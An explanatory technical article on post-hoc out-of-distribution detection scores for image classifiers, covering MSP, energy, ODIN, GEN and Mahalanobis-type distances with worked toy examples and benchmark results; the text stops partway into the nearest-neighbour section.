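# Post-hoc scoring functions for out-of-distribution detection: how they work and why their rankings change

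## What is a post-hoc score, and how is it graded?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that a trained classifier should not classify. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie, which it should reject rather than label as a dish. In-distribution (ID) inputs, which the classifier should accept, resemble its training data and show one of its classes. A post-hoc score is a number, computed from a trained classifier without retraining, that indicates how familiar an input looks.

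Most of the research concerns image classifiers. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a simple score and the metrics that the field still reports. Later papers usually cite it as 2017, the year of its conference publication.

### From an image to a class

A neural-network classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, by far the larger part, turns an input x into a list of numbers, the penultimate features h(x). The last layer is linear. It multiplies the features by a weight matrix W, which has one row per class, and adds a bias vector b:

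logits = W h(x) + b

The logits are the classifier's raw outputs, one per class, and each is a weighted sum of the same features. A ResNet-18, a common small image network, has 512 features; trained on ten classes, it reduces them to ten logits. The softmax function then turns the logits ℓ into probabilities:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

These probabilities cover only the training classes and always add up to one, so no probability is left for "none of these". The classifier returns the class with the largest logit, whatever the input. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, give the example of a photograph of rocks that a network classified as a baseball. Adding an "other" class would not fully solve this because, as they point out, nobody can train on every possible unknown object.

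A classifier often assigns most of the probability to one class even when the input is unfamiliar. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the exponential magnifies those differences. With two classes, a gap of 3 gives the leading class a probability of 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this is a general property of a large class of networks. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a network built from it and linear layers is piecewise linear. If almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually stays within one linear region. The logits grow at different rates there, so the gap between the top logit and the rest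 grows without limit and the top probability tends to 100%. The proof requires the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights within a region. It also requires unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. The theorem still rules out any general guarantee that high confidence means a familiar input.

### The score and the refusal rule

A detector adds one step to the classifier. It computes a score S(x) and compares it with a threshold λ:

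accept x if S(x) ≥ λ, otherwise refuse it

By convention, a higher score means a more familiar input. Some papers use the opposite sign, so their scores must be multiplied by −1 to match. Engineers typically choose the threshold λ so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, which requires only in-distribution data. The detector will then wrongly reject about one in twenty in-distribution inputs.

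This rule depends only on the order of the scores, not their absolute size. For example, the digit classifier averages 91% confidence on noise, but real digits tend to get even higher confidence. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test, a random digit outscored a random noise image about 90% of the time.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, name the practical attractions of working post hoc. Retraining a large network is expensive, and a post-hoc method works on a network that somebody else has already trained. It also requires no examples of the unknown inputs for training, which is convenient because nobody has them before deployment. (Many methods do have settings to tune, and tuning often brings in some OOD images after all.)

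A post-hoc detector doesn't change classification accuracy as long as the label is still computed from the original image and features. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, perturb the image before scoring it, but note that once the detector has accepted an image, the original can go through the original network for its label. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, clip large features, and at their preferred setting, classifying from the clipped features lowers ImageNet accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%. Using the unclipped features for the label restores the lost accuracy and requires only a second pass through the last layer.

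### Three families of scores

Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort post-hoc methods by the quantity that each one works on.

Output scores use only the logits or the softmax probabilities. They include Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number. These scores require almost no computation.

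Feature scores measure how far an image's penultimate features lie from those of the training images. The main examples are the Mahalanobis distance, the nearest-neighbour score (KNN) and ViM. They need access to the training data at least once, to compute statistics or store features, but Kim and colleagues note that privacy rules often prevent this access.

Activation shaping changes the penultimate features before scoring. ReAct clips them, ASH prunes and rescales them, and SCALE only rescales them. The altered features then pass through the last layer, and an output score, most often energy, is computed from the result. A shaping method therefore needs an output score to form a complete detector, and its results depend partly on which score is used.

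Papers sometimes classify the same method differently. ViM, for example, computes an extra logit from a feature measurement. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) lists it among the logit-based methods, but five months later Kim and Yoon, writing with Jin, listed it among the feature-based ones. Krumpl and colleagues put it in a hybrid group with ReAct, ASH and SCALE. The label doesn't change how the score is computed, but a sentence such as "feature-based methods do best on this benchmark" can mean different things in different papers.

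### AUROC and FPR95, by counting

Accuracy is a poor way to grade a detector, because if 99% of the test inputs are in-distribution (ID), a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but catches no out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore adopted the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. The area is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

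FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

We can compute both from ten made-up scores. Suppose five ID inputs score 10, 9, 7, 5 and 3, and five OOD inputs score 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

| OOD score | ID scores above it | Accepted at threshold 3? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 5 | no |
| 1 | 5 | no |
| 0 | 5 | no |

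There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one ID and one OOD input, and the score ranks 2 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 21 of them correctly, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 84%. For FPR95, the threshold must let through at least 95% of the ID inputs, which here means all five. The threshold is therefore 3, and two of the five OOD inputs also pass, so FPR95 is 40%.

If the lowest ID score drops from 3 to 0.5, the ID inputs score higher in 19 pairs instead of 21, and the AUROC falls to 76%. The threshold also drops to 0.5, so four OOD inputs pass and FPR95 doubles to 80%. Any single image has less effect in a real test set, because with 45,000 ID images, 2,250 fall below the threshold. Still, FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs, while the AUROC averages over all of them.

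Neither number measures what share of a detector's refusals will be correct in use, because that also depends on how common OOD inputs are. If 100 of 1,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% refuses 60 of them, but it also refuses 45 of the 900 familiar inputs, so more than two in five refusals are false alarms. That proportion would be higher if OOD inputs were rarer.

The name FPR95 is also ambiguous, because a false positive rate depends on which class is called "positive". *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) documents that some papers choose ID and others OOD. With OOD as positive, the threshold must catch 95% of the OOD inputs, and the metric becomes the share of ID inputs wrongly refused. In the first list above, the detector must then refuse every input with a score of 8 or less, including the ID inputs at 7, 5 and 3. This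 makes the FPR95 60% instead of 40% on the same scores. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers cite one another while switching between the two versions without saying so. The AUROC is the same under either choice, because reversing both the labels and the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

### What counts as unfamiliar

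An image can differ from the training data by showing a new class (semantic shift) or by showing a known class in an altered style or setting (covariate shift). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. In its examples, a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system with no bicycle class, and driving at night is a covariate shift for a system trained on daytime data.

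In standard benchmarks, detectors should reject only semantic shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a blurry dog, which is still a dog and which the classifier should still recognise. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any training class, even in the background.

A score is computed without the true label, though, so it cannot directly distinguish one kind of shift from another. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a class their network had learned. The prediction did not change, but the image's rank by the ViM and ReAct scores fell by 38.4% and 39.6%. Conversely, a viola is formally a new class for a classifier trained on violins but not violas, even though the two look so similar that people mislabel violas. Yang and colleagues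 left such pairs out of their test set. They also describe a rival definition, from work on failure detection, under which an image counts as ID only if the model classifies it correctly. Under that definition, the boundary between ID and OOD depends on the model as well as the data, which can change which detector looks good.

Benchmarks divide their OOD test sets into near-OOD, whose images closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD, whose images clearly differ from them. The usual grouping comes from OpenOOD, a shared collection of test sets and code. Recent work such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this grouping.

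| Training data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR networks, the near-OOD sets show objects, like the training data, while the far-OOD sets show digits (MNIST and SVHN), surface patterns or scenes. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD as semantic shift alone and far-OOD as semantic shift plus an obvious covariate shift. A good far-OOD result may therefore come partly from detecting a change in style.

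ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that test sets can't be divided into near and far by content, so Zhang and colleagues looked at how well existing detectors did on each set and labelled the hard ones near. The near sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories in the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand.

"Near" thus means "similar" in one benchmark and "difficult" in the other, and the datasets most similar to the training data are not always the most difficult to detect. MSP reaches an AUROC of 76.02% on near-OOD and 85.23% on far-OOD with a network trained on ImageNet, but 80.27% on near-OOD and 77.76% on far-OOD with one trained on CIFAR-100.

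### A small network to work through by hand

Real networks have too many features for pencil and paper, so a toy network will serve to show the arithmetic of each score. It has four features, two classes, zero bias and these weights:

- class 1: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- class 2: (0, 0, 1, 1)

The logit of class 1 is thus the sum of the first two features, and the logit of class 2 is the sum of the last two. All the features are non-negative, as they are in a ResNet, where the last features pass through a ReLU. Vision transformers (ViT), a newer type of image network, produce some negative features, and Kim and colleagues show that this interferes with some of the shaping methods.

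| Input | Features | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A (familiar) | (3, 2.5, 1.5, 1) | (5.5, 2.5) |
| B (unfamiliar) | (6, 1.2, 0, 0.8) | (7.2, 0.8) |

Both sets of features add up to 8, but A spreads that total fairly evenly while B has three quarters of it in one feature. B is based on a pattern that Sun and colleagues found in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The average activation was nearly constant across features for familiar images but varied widely for OOD images, with sharp peaks at some features.

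The toy classifier assigns both inputs to class 1. The unfamiliar input, B, has the larger class 1 logit (7.2 versus 5.5) and a larger margin over class 2.

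## How do scores computed from the classifier's outputs work?

The simplest post-hoc scores need only the logits ℓ. Three of them are one-line formulas:

- MSP: max_k p_k
- maximum logit: max_k ℓ_k
- energy score: log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score, named after energy-based models, which assign low energy to likely inputs. The score is the negative of the free energy, so likely inputs get higher scores.

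The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. It always exceeds the largest logit, but by no more than the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 0.69 for two classes and 6.91 for a thousand. When one logit is far above the rest, the energy score and the maximum logit are almost equal.

For the toy network's familiar input A, with logits (5.5, 2.5), the exponentials are 244.7 and 12.2. MSP is 244.7 / 256.9 = 0.953 and the energy score is log 256.9 = 5.55. For the unfamiliar input B, with logits (7.2, 0.8), MSP is 0.998 and the energy score is 7.20. All three scores wrongly rank B above A.

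### What MSP leaves out

MSP is exp(ℓ_max) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Taking logarithms gives an identity that Liu and colleagues use to explain its weakness:

log MSP = ℓ_max − log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k) = maximum logit − energy score

For A, this is 5.5 − 5.5486 = −0.0486, and exp(−0.0486) is 0.953 again. Since the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, MSP doesn't reflect their overall level. Liu and colleagues argue that the maximum logit and the energy score tend to be higher for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other cancels useful signal. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gives a CIFAR-10 image and a house number from SVHN MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

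The toy example can't show this benefit because A's two logits sum to 8, as do B's. When two logits have a fixed sum, all three scores increase with the gap between them.

With more classes, the scores can disagree. MSP depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the second-highest, while the maximum logit and the energy score depend on how high the top logit is. Suppose a classifier has twelve classes, three of them similar dog breeds. A familiar dog gets a logit of 10 for each of the three breeds and 0 for the other nine classes. An unfamiliar object gets 4 for one class and 0 for the other eleven.

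| Score | Familiar dog | Unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 4 |
| Energy score | 11.10 | 4.18 |

MSP is low for the dog because the classifier can't distinguish between the breeds, even though it detects strong evidence of a dog. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed the maximum logit for large label sets, which often contain many similar classes.

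On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised the average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, AUROC rose from 80% to 87% on Textures and from 79% to 83% on Places365. With a network trained on the 365 scene categories of Places365, the average AUROC over five OOD sets rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of 69 scene categories the network had not learned, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%, and FPR95 got slightly worse. So the maximum logit helped with many classes, but least on the OOD images that most resembled the training data.

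### ODIN and GEN

ODIN, by Liang and colleagues, keeps MSP but changes what goes into it. First it divides every logit by a temperature T, often 1,000, before applying the softmax. This makes the probabilities nearly equal, but ranking images by their highest probability is still informative. Liang and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to show that the score then depends almost entirely on the top logit's average lead over the other logits. In the twelve-class example, that lead is 8.2 for the dog and 4 for the unfamiliar object, so temperature scaling also corrects the ranking there. With two classes, temperature scaling can't change the ranking, because the average lead is the same as the lead over the second-highest logit.

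Liang and colleagues give a real example of the same effect. A DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 gave a photograph of a dog a high logit for "dog", a fairly high one for "cat" and a much lower one for "truck". For an unfamiliar image, all the logits below the top one were close together. At T = 1, the fairly high "cat" logit greatly lowers the dog photograph's score, but at high temperatures it carries no more weight than any other class's logit.

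ODIN's second step shifts each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the top probability, then runs the network again. Finding that direction requires a backward pass. Familiar images tend to have larger gradients, so their scores rise more. On the DenseNet, the two steps together cut FPR95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet images from 34.7% to 4.3%. However, Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD test set, an advantage that MSP did not have.

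GEN, short for generalised entropy, uses the whole list of probabilities. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, define the score as

−Σ_k p_k^γ (1 − p_k)^γ

where γ is between 0 and 1 and the sum covers only the M most probable classes. The score is highest, at zero, when one class has all the probability. A small γ, such as 0.1, makes the function very steep near 0 and 1, so even slight departures from certainty lower the score noticeably. The same steepness magnifies random variation among hundreds of tiny probabilities, which is why GEN drops the tail. Across six ImageNet classifiers, GEN improved the average AUROC by at least 3.5% over the post-hoc methods that it was compared with.

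GEN also helps test the explanation that Liu, Owens and colleagues gave for MSP's weakness. Like MSP, it uses only softmax probabilities, so it discards the overall level of the logits. Yet on a Swin transformer, GEN had a higher AUROC than the energy score on all four OOD sets, with 89.4% against 82.8% on Textures. At least for that network, the differences between logits contained enough information to beat the energy score, and MSP used them poorly.

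None of these methods corrects the ranking of A and B in the toy network. At γ = 0.1, GEN gives A a score of −1.47 and B a score of −1.05, and ODIN's temperature step at T = 1,000 gives them 0.5008 and 0.5016. Every score so far is a function of the logits, and B's logits look like those of a very clear example of class 1.

### Does energy measure how common an input is?

Liu and colleagues also argued for energy on theoretical grounds, saying it is "provably aligned with the density of inputs". The density p(x) is high where training-like inputs are common and low where they are rare, so a score that ranked inputs by density would have a clear meaning.

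The idea goes back to Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They observed that the logits of any classifier can define a density over inputs:

p(x) = Σ_k exp(ℓ_k(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the total probability one. The logarithm of this density is the energy score minus log Z, so the density and the energy score rank inputs identically. But the model defines this density, and it need not match the data. To make it match, Grathwohl and colleagues added a term to the training loss that ordinary classifiers don't have, which required generating samples from the model during training.

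Without it, the loss does not fix the level of the energy. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log p_y for the true class y, or

−ℓ_y + log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

Adding any function c(x) of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities, predictions and cross-entropy loss unchanged. The loss stays the same because its first term, the negative logit of the true class, falls by c(x), while its second term, the log-sum-exp of the logits, rises by c(x). But the energy score rises by c(x), which can differ from one input to the next.

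In the toy network, a fifth feature with a weight of 1 for both classes would have this effect. If its value is 2 for A and 0 for B, A's logits become (7.5, 4.5). A's MSP is still 0.953 and the loss is unchanged, but A's energy score rises to 7.55, above B's 7.20, which reverses their ranking.

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, gave a counterexample a year after the energy paper, of which Li was also a co-author. Take one-dimensional inputs from two equally common classes, each with a normal distribution of variance 1, centred at −2 and +2. A linear classifier with logits −2x − 2 and 2x − 2 gives exactly the right class probabilities everywhere. We can compare its scores with the true density at three points:

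| Input x | MSP | Energy score | Log of true density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (between the classes) | 0.500 | −1.31 | −2.92 |
| 2 (centre of a class) | 0.9997 | 2.00 | −1.61 |
| 10 (far from both) | 1.000 | 18.00 | −33.61 |

The point at 10 is eight standard deviations from the nearest class centre, yet it has by far the highest energy score. MSP fails there too. Subtracting x²/2 from both logits would make the energy score equal the log density up to a constant, without changing the classifier's probabilities. Training on labels alone therefore can't determine whether the energy score rises or falls with density.

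Morteza and Li built a score on the corrected logits, but it needs the classes to be normally distributed. *ConjNorm* (2024) shows that the score matches the density noticeably less well when the data come from a mixture of a normal and a Gamma distribution.

*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) still repeated the density claim as a reason for using energy. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) then proved the general version of the objection. Marín (2026) concludes in *ZeroPoint* that thresholding the energy relies on "regularities that training happens to produce".

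Even a correct density would not guarantee good detection. Grathwohl and colleagues report that Glow, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 to estimate density, reached an AUROC of only 0.05 against SVHN, so it nearly always gave images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. Their own jointly trained classifier reached 0.67 with its density and 0.89 with its MSP. Liu and colleagues' energy score reached 0.91 on the same datasets with an ordinary classifier. The networks differ, but the energy score evidently doesn't work because it estimates density well.

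### What training does to the energy

A better argument for energy is based on how gradient descent behaves. Liu and colleagues sketched it, and *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) restated it for classifiers of graph data. It is easiest to follow if we treat the logits as what gradient descent adjusts.

The gradient of the cross-entropy is p_y − 1 for the true class's logit and p_k for each other logit. A small step of size η therefore raises the true logit by η(1 − p_y) and lowers each of the others by η p_k. To first order, the free energy changes by

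η (Σ_k p_k² − p_y)

If the classifier ranks the true class first, no probability exceeds p_y. Then Σ p_k² ≤ p_y Σ p_k = p_y, so the change in free energy is never positive and the energy score never falls. If A were a training image of class 1, its energy score would rise by 0.043η, but if its true class were 2, the score would fall by 0.862η. A well-trained network ranks the true class first for nearly all its training images, so training tends to raise their energy scores.

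The same step also leaves the average logit unchanged, because the rise in the true logit equals the total fall in the others. Similarly, under plain gradient descent, the updates to the different classes' rows of last-layer weights cancel, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, pulls the sum of the rows towards zero. Adding any offset c(x) to all the logits leaves the loss unchanged, but this kind of training does little to make the last layer produce one. That would help explain how GEN can do so well without the overall level of the logits. It also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that raising the temperature makes energy a worse detector, since at high temperatures the energy score becomes the average logit plus a constant.

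This argument has a large gap because it only covers training images. All inputs share the same weights, so a training step that raises the energy score of a familiar image can also raise the score of an unfamiliar one. B gets its high score this way, from one large feature that has a positive weight for class 1. The argument also assumes plain cross-entropy on ordinary labels, and popular changes to training, such as label smoothing and mixup, can make the logits less useful for detection.

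Offsets can also differ between classes. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get larger logits than others on average, even when the evidence for a given image is no stronger. It therefore subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

A more direct remedy is to include the energy score in the training loss. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network with a loss that penalized ID images scoring below 23 and images from a large outside collection scoring above 5. Fine-tuning lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 33.01% to 3.32%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that energy trained this way is equivalent to a classifier that separates ID from OOD inputs. This training fixes the score's level, but it requires retraining and outlier images, so the result is no longer a post-hoc score.

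### The original test

The main evidence for energy as a post-hoc score came from a WideResNet, a wider variant of ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues compared energy with MSP on six OOD sets. Two of the sets in the table, LSUN and iSUN, contain photographs of scenes.

| OOD set | FPR95, MSP → energy | AUROC, MSP → energy |
|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.03 → 33.68 | 89.83 → 92.62 |
| Places365 | 59.48 → 40.14 | 88.20 → 89.89 |
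| Textures | 59.28 → 52.79 | 88.50 → 85.22 |
| SVHN | 48.49 → 35.59 | 91.89 → 90.96 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 → 8.26 | 95.65 → 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 → 27.58 | 91.37 → 94.24 |
| Average | 51.04 → 33.01 | 90.90 → 91.88 |

The abstract reports the 18-point drop in average FPR95. Average AUROC rose by less than one point, and AUROC fell on Textures and SVHN while FPR95 improved on both.

Both can happen because the AUROC, unlike FPR95, depends on how far above the threshold the accepted OOD images rank. Suppose there are five ID and five OOD images. With one score, three OOD images land just above the lowest ID image and below the other four. FPR95 is 60%, but only 3 of the 25 ID-OOD pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 88%. With another score, a single OOD image lands above all five ID images. FPR95 drops to 20%, but 5 pairs are now in the wrong order, so the AUROC drops to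 80%.

Something similar must have happened on Textures, where fewer images passed the threshold with energy, but those that did ranked higher among the familiar ones. The identity suggests why. An ambiguous familiar image, such as a dog that could be a cat, has a low MSP but can still have a high energy score, which raises the lowest ID scores and therefore the threshold. A texture that produces one very large logit can also outscore most ordinary photographs, as B outscores A.

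The disagreement can also go the other way. With a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, energy raised the AUROC on SVHN from 71.44% to 73.99%, but FPR95 worsened slightly, from 84.59% to 85.82%. Averaged over the six sets, energy was better on both metrics for this network, with FPR95 falling from 80.41% to 73.60% and AUROC rising from 75.53% to 79.56%.

Liu and colleagues also ran ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance on the CIFAR-10 network. Of the scores that needed no fine-tuning, energy had the best average FPR95, at 33.01%, against 35.71% for ODIN and 37.08% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis had the best average AUROC, at 93.27%, largely because of the two sets where energy had done worse than MSP, Textures and SVHN. Its FPR95 was 15.00% on Textures, against 52.79% for energy, and 12.89% on SVHN, against 35.59%. On Places365, energy did better, with an FPR95 of 40.14% against 68.57% for Mahalanobis.

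## How do distance and residual scores use the features?

The last layer of a classifier discards information that could help detection. In the toy network, features of (3.6, 3.6, 0.4, 0.4) produce the same logits as B's features, (6, 1.2, 0, 0.8), so no output score can distinguish that even pattern from B's single peak. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reduces 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit.

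Distance and residual scores recover some of this information by comparing an image's penultimate features with those of the training images. For the toy network, suppose one training image has features t = (2.8, 2.6, 1.5, 1.1). A's features nearly match t, while B's do not. A real training set can have a million such vectors, and the methods differ mainly in how they summarise these vectors and measure distance.

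### The Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, modelled the features of each class as a multivariate normal distribution. Their method computes the mean μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class means, averaged over all classes. The score is

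S(x) = max_c −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean, with deviations weighted less in directions where the training features vary more.

Suppose t is the mean of class 1, the mean of class 2 is further away, and Σ is the identity matrix. The squared distance is then 0.06 for A and 14.54 for B. Most of B's total, 10.24, comes from its first feature, which is 6, compared with 2.8 in t. If that feature had a within-class variance of 4 instead of 1, its contribution would fall to 2.56 and B's total to 6.86.

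Lee and colleagues justified the normal distributions by relating them to the softmax classifier. If the features h in each class are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the log probability of each class contains the term −½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h. This term is the same for all classes, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms are linear in h, as are the logits of an ordinary classifier. They also found that assigning images to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax.

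This doesn't show that the features are normally distributed, because a linear classifier can also work well on features that aren't. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on the features of each class and rejected normality.

The term that cancels in the softmax is still useful for detection. In Morteza and Li's one-dimensional example, with classes centred at −2 and +2, the energy score was highest at x = 10, far from both centres. The Mahalanobis score is 0 at a class centre, −4 midway between the classes and −64 at x = 10, so it ranks these points in the same order as the true density.

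The full method of Lee and colleagues has two more steps. Like ODIN, it shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score. It also computes a score at several layers of the network and combines them with weights from a logistic regression. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the OOD set, these steps made a large difference:

| Method | SVHN images detected at 95% ID acceptance | AUROC |
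|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.47% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 86.55% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| with pixel shift | 92.26% | 98.30% |
| with several layers | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| with both | 96.42% | 99.14% |

The last-layer distance beat MSP but not ODIN. The paper's headline result also used the full Mahalanobis method. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, it detected 90.9% of LSUN images, while ODIN detected 45.6%. Lee and colleagues had tuned both methods on 1,000 LSUN images. When they tuned on adversarial images instead, which require no OOD data, Mahalanobis detected 56.6% and ODIN 31.6%.

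Later papers mostly compute the Mahalanobis distance from the penultimate features alone. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding lower layers reduced the average AUROC over four OOD sets from 86.62% to 56% with BiT, a ResNet variant trained on ImageNet. Two results listed under "Mahalanobis" may therefore come from very different detectors.

### Relative Mahalanobis: removing what the classes share

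*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examines why the distance often fails on OOD images that resemble the training classes. The squared distance is a sum of contributions, one for each eigenvector of Σ. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, images from CIFAR-10 had clearly larger contributions than familiar images in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions, the two groups had similar contributions, which made up a large part of the total and obscured the difference.

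The relative Mahalanobis distance fits one more normal distribution to the whole training set, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the distance to it:

relative distance to class c = distance to class c − distance to the global distribution

The score is the negative of the smallest relative distance. Suppose two classes have means of −3 and +3 along one direction, each with a variance of 1. The variance of the whole training set is then 10. An input at 0, between the classes, has a squared distance of 9 to each class and 0 to the global mean, so its relative distance is 9. An input at +3 has a relative distance of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. In a direction where both classes have the same mean and variance, the class and global distances are equal, so they cancel.

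Ren and colleagues checked this explanation on simulated data in which ID and OOD inputs differed in only one direction. The plain distance reached an AUROC of 83.13% and the relative distance 100%. Their main results came from WideResNets and, for genetic sequences, a one-dimensional convolutional network:

| AUROC | MSP | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic sequences | 66.53% | 53.10% | 68.98% |
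| Trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 as OOD | 89.27% | 88.49% | 89.71% |
| Trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 as OOD | 80.14% | 74.91% | 81.01% |

The revision mostly brought the distance up to the level of MSP. The revised distance beat MSP by less than one point on the image tests and was more stable during training than the plain distance. On the genetic sequences, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66.19% to 53.10% between two checkpoints, even though classification accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%.

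The correction is not always needed. With a vision transformer pre-trained on a large dataset and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance did slightly better than the corrected one, at 94.42% against 93.09%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning had already removed most of the features that the classes share with the OOD images. Because the correction cancels the contribution of the shared directions, an input that is unusual only in those directions will get an ordinary score.

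*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) confirms that the plain distance performs poorly on near-OOD images with a ResNet-18. The paper's covariance adjustment improved both the plain and relative distances.

### Mahalanobis++: removing the length of the features

The Mahalanobis distance works very well with some ImageNet networks and poorly with others of similar accuracy. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced this to the Euclidean length of the feature vector, ‖h‖. In the networks where the distance did poorly, length varied much more between images than it would if the features were normally distributed with a shared covariance.

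In one such network, a SwinV2-B transformer, the Mahalanobis distance was large for long features and small for short ones, whether or not the image was in-distribution. Many OOD images had short features, so the detector accepted them. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the features of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. A likely reason is that features spread more widely in some classes than in others, so a single covariance is too wide for some classes, and short features fall within the range it allows.

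The proposed remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. On NINCO, this cut the SwinV2-B's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD sets, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Only three networks got worse. Two were vision transformers trained with the augreg recipe, and their feature lengths already varied about as much as the normal model predicts. The third was a ResNet-50.

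Normalising also fixed a failure on single-colour images. These images produce small activations and therefore short features, so the plain distance often accepted them as in-distribution. With a SwinV2, the plain distance failed 10 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images, where failing meant an FPR95 of 10% or more, and the normalised distance failed none.

However, the length of a feature vector can contain useful information. Scaling t to a tenth of its length would reduce the toy network's logits to (0.54, 0.26) and its energy score from 5.46 to 1.10, but the two vectors are identical after normalisation.

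### Deep nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour score, KNN, doesn't assume that features follow any particular distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues normalise all the training features and store them. For a new image, the method finds the k-th closest stored vector, z_(k), and computes

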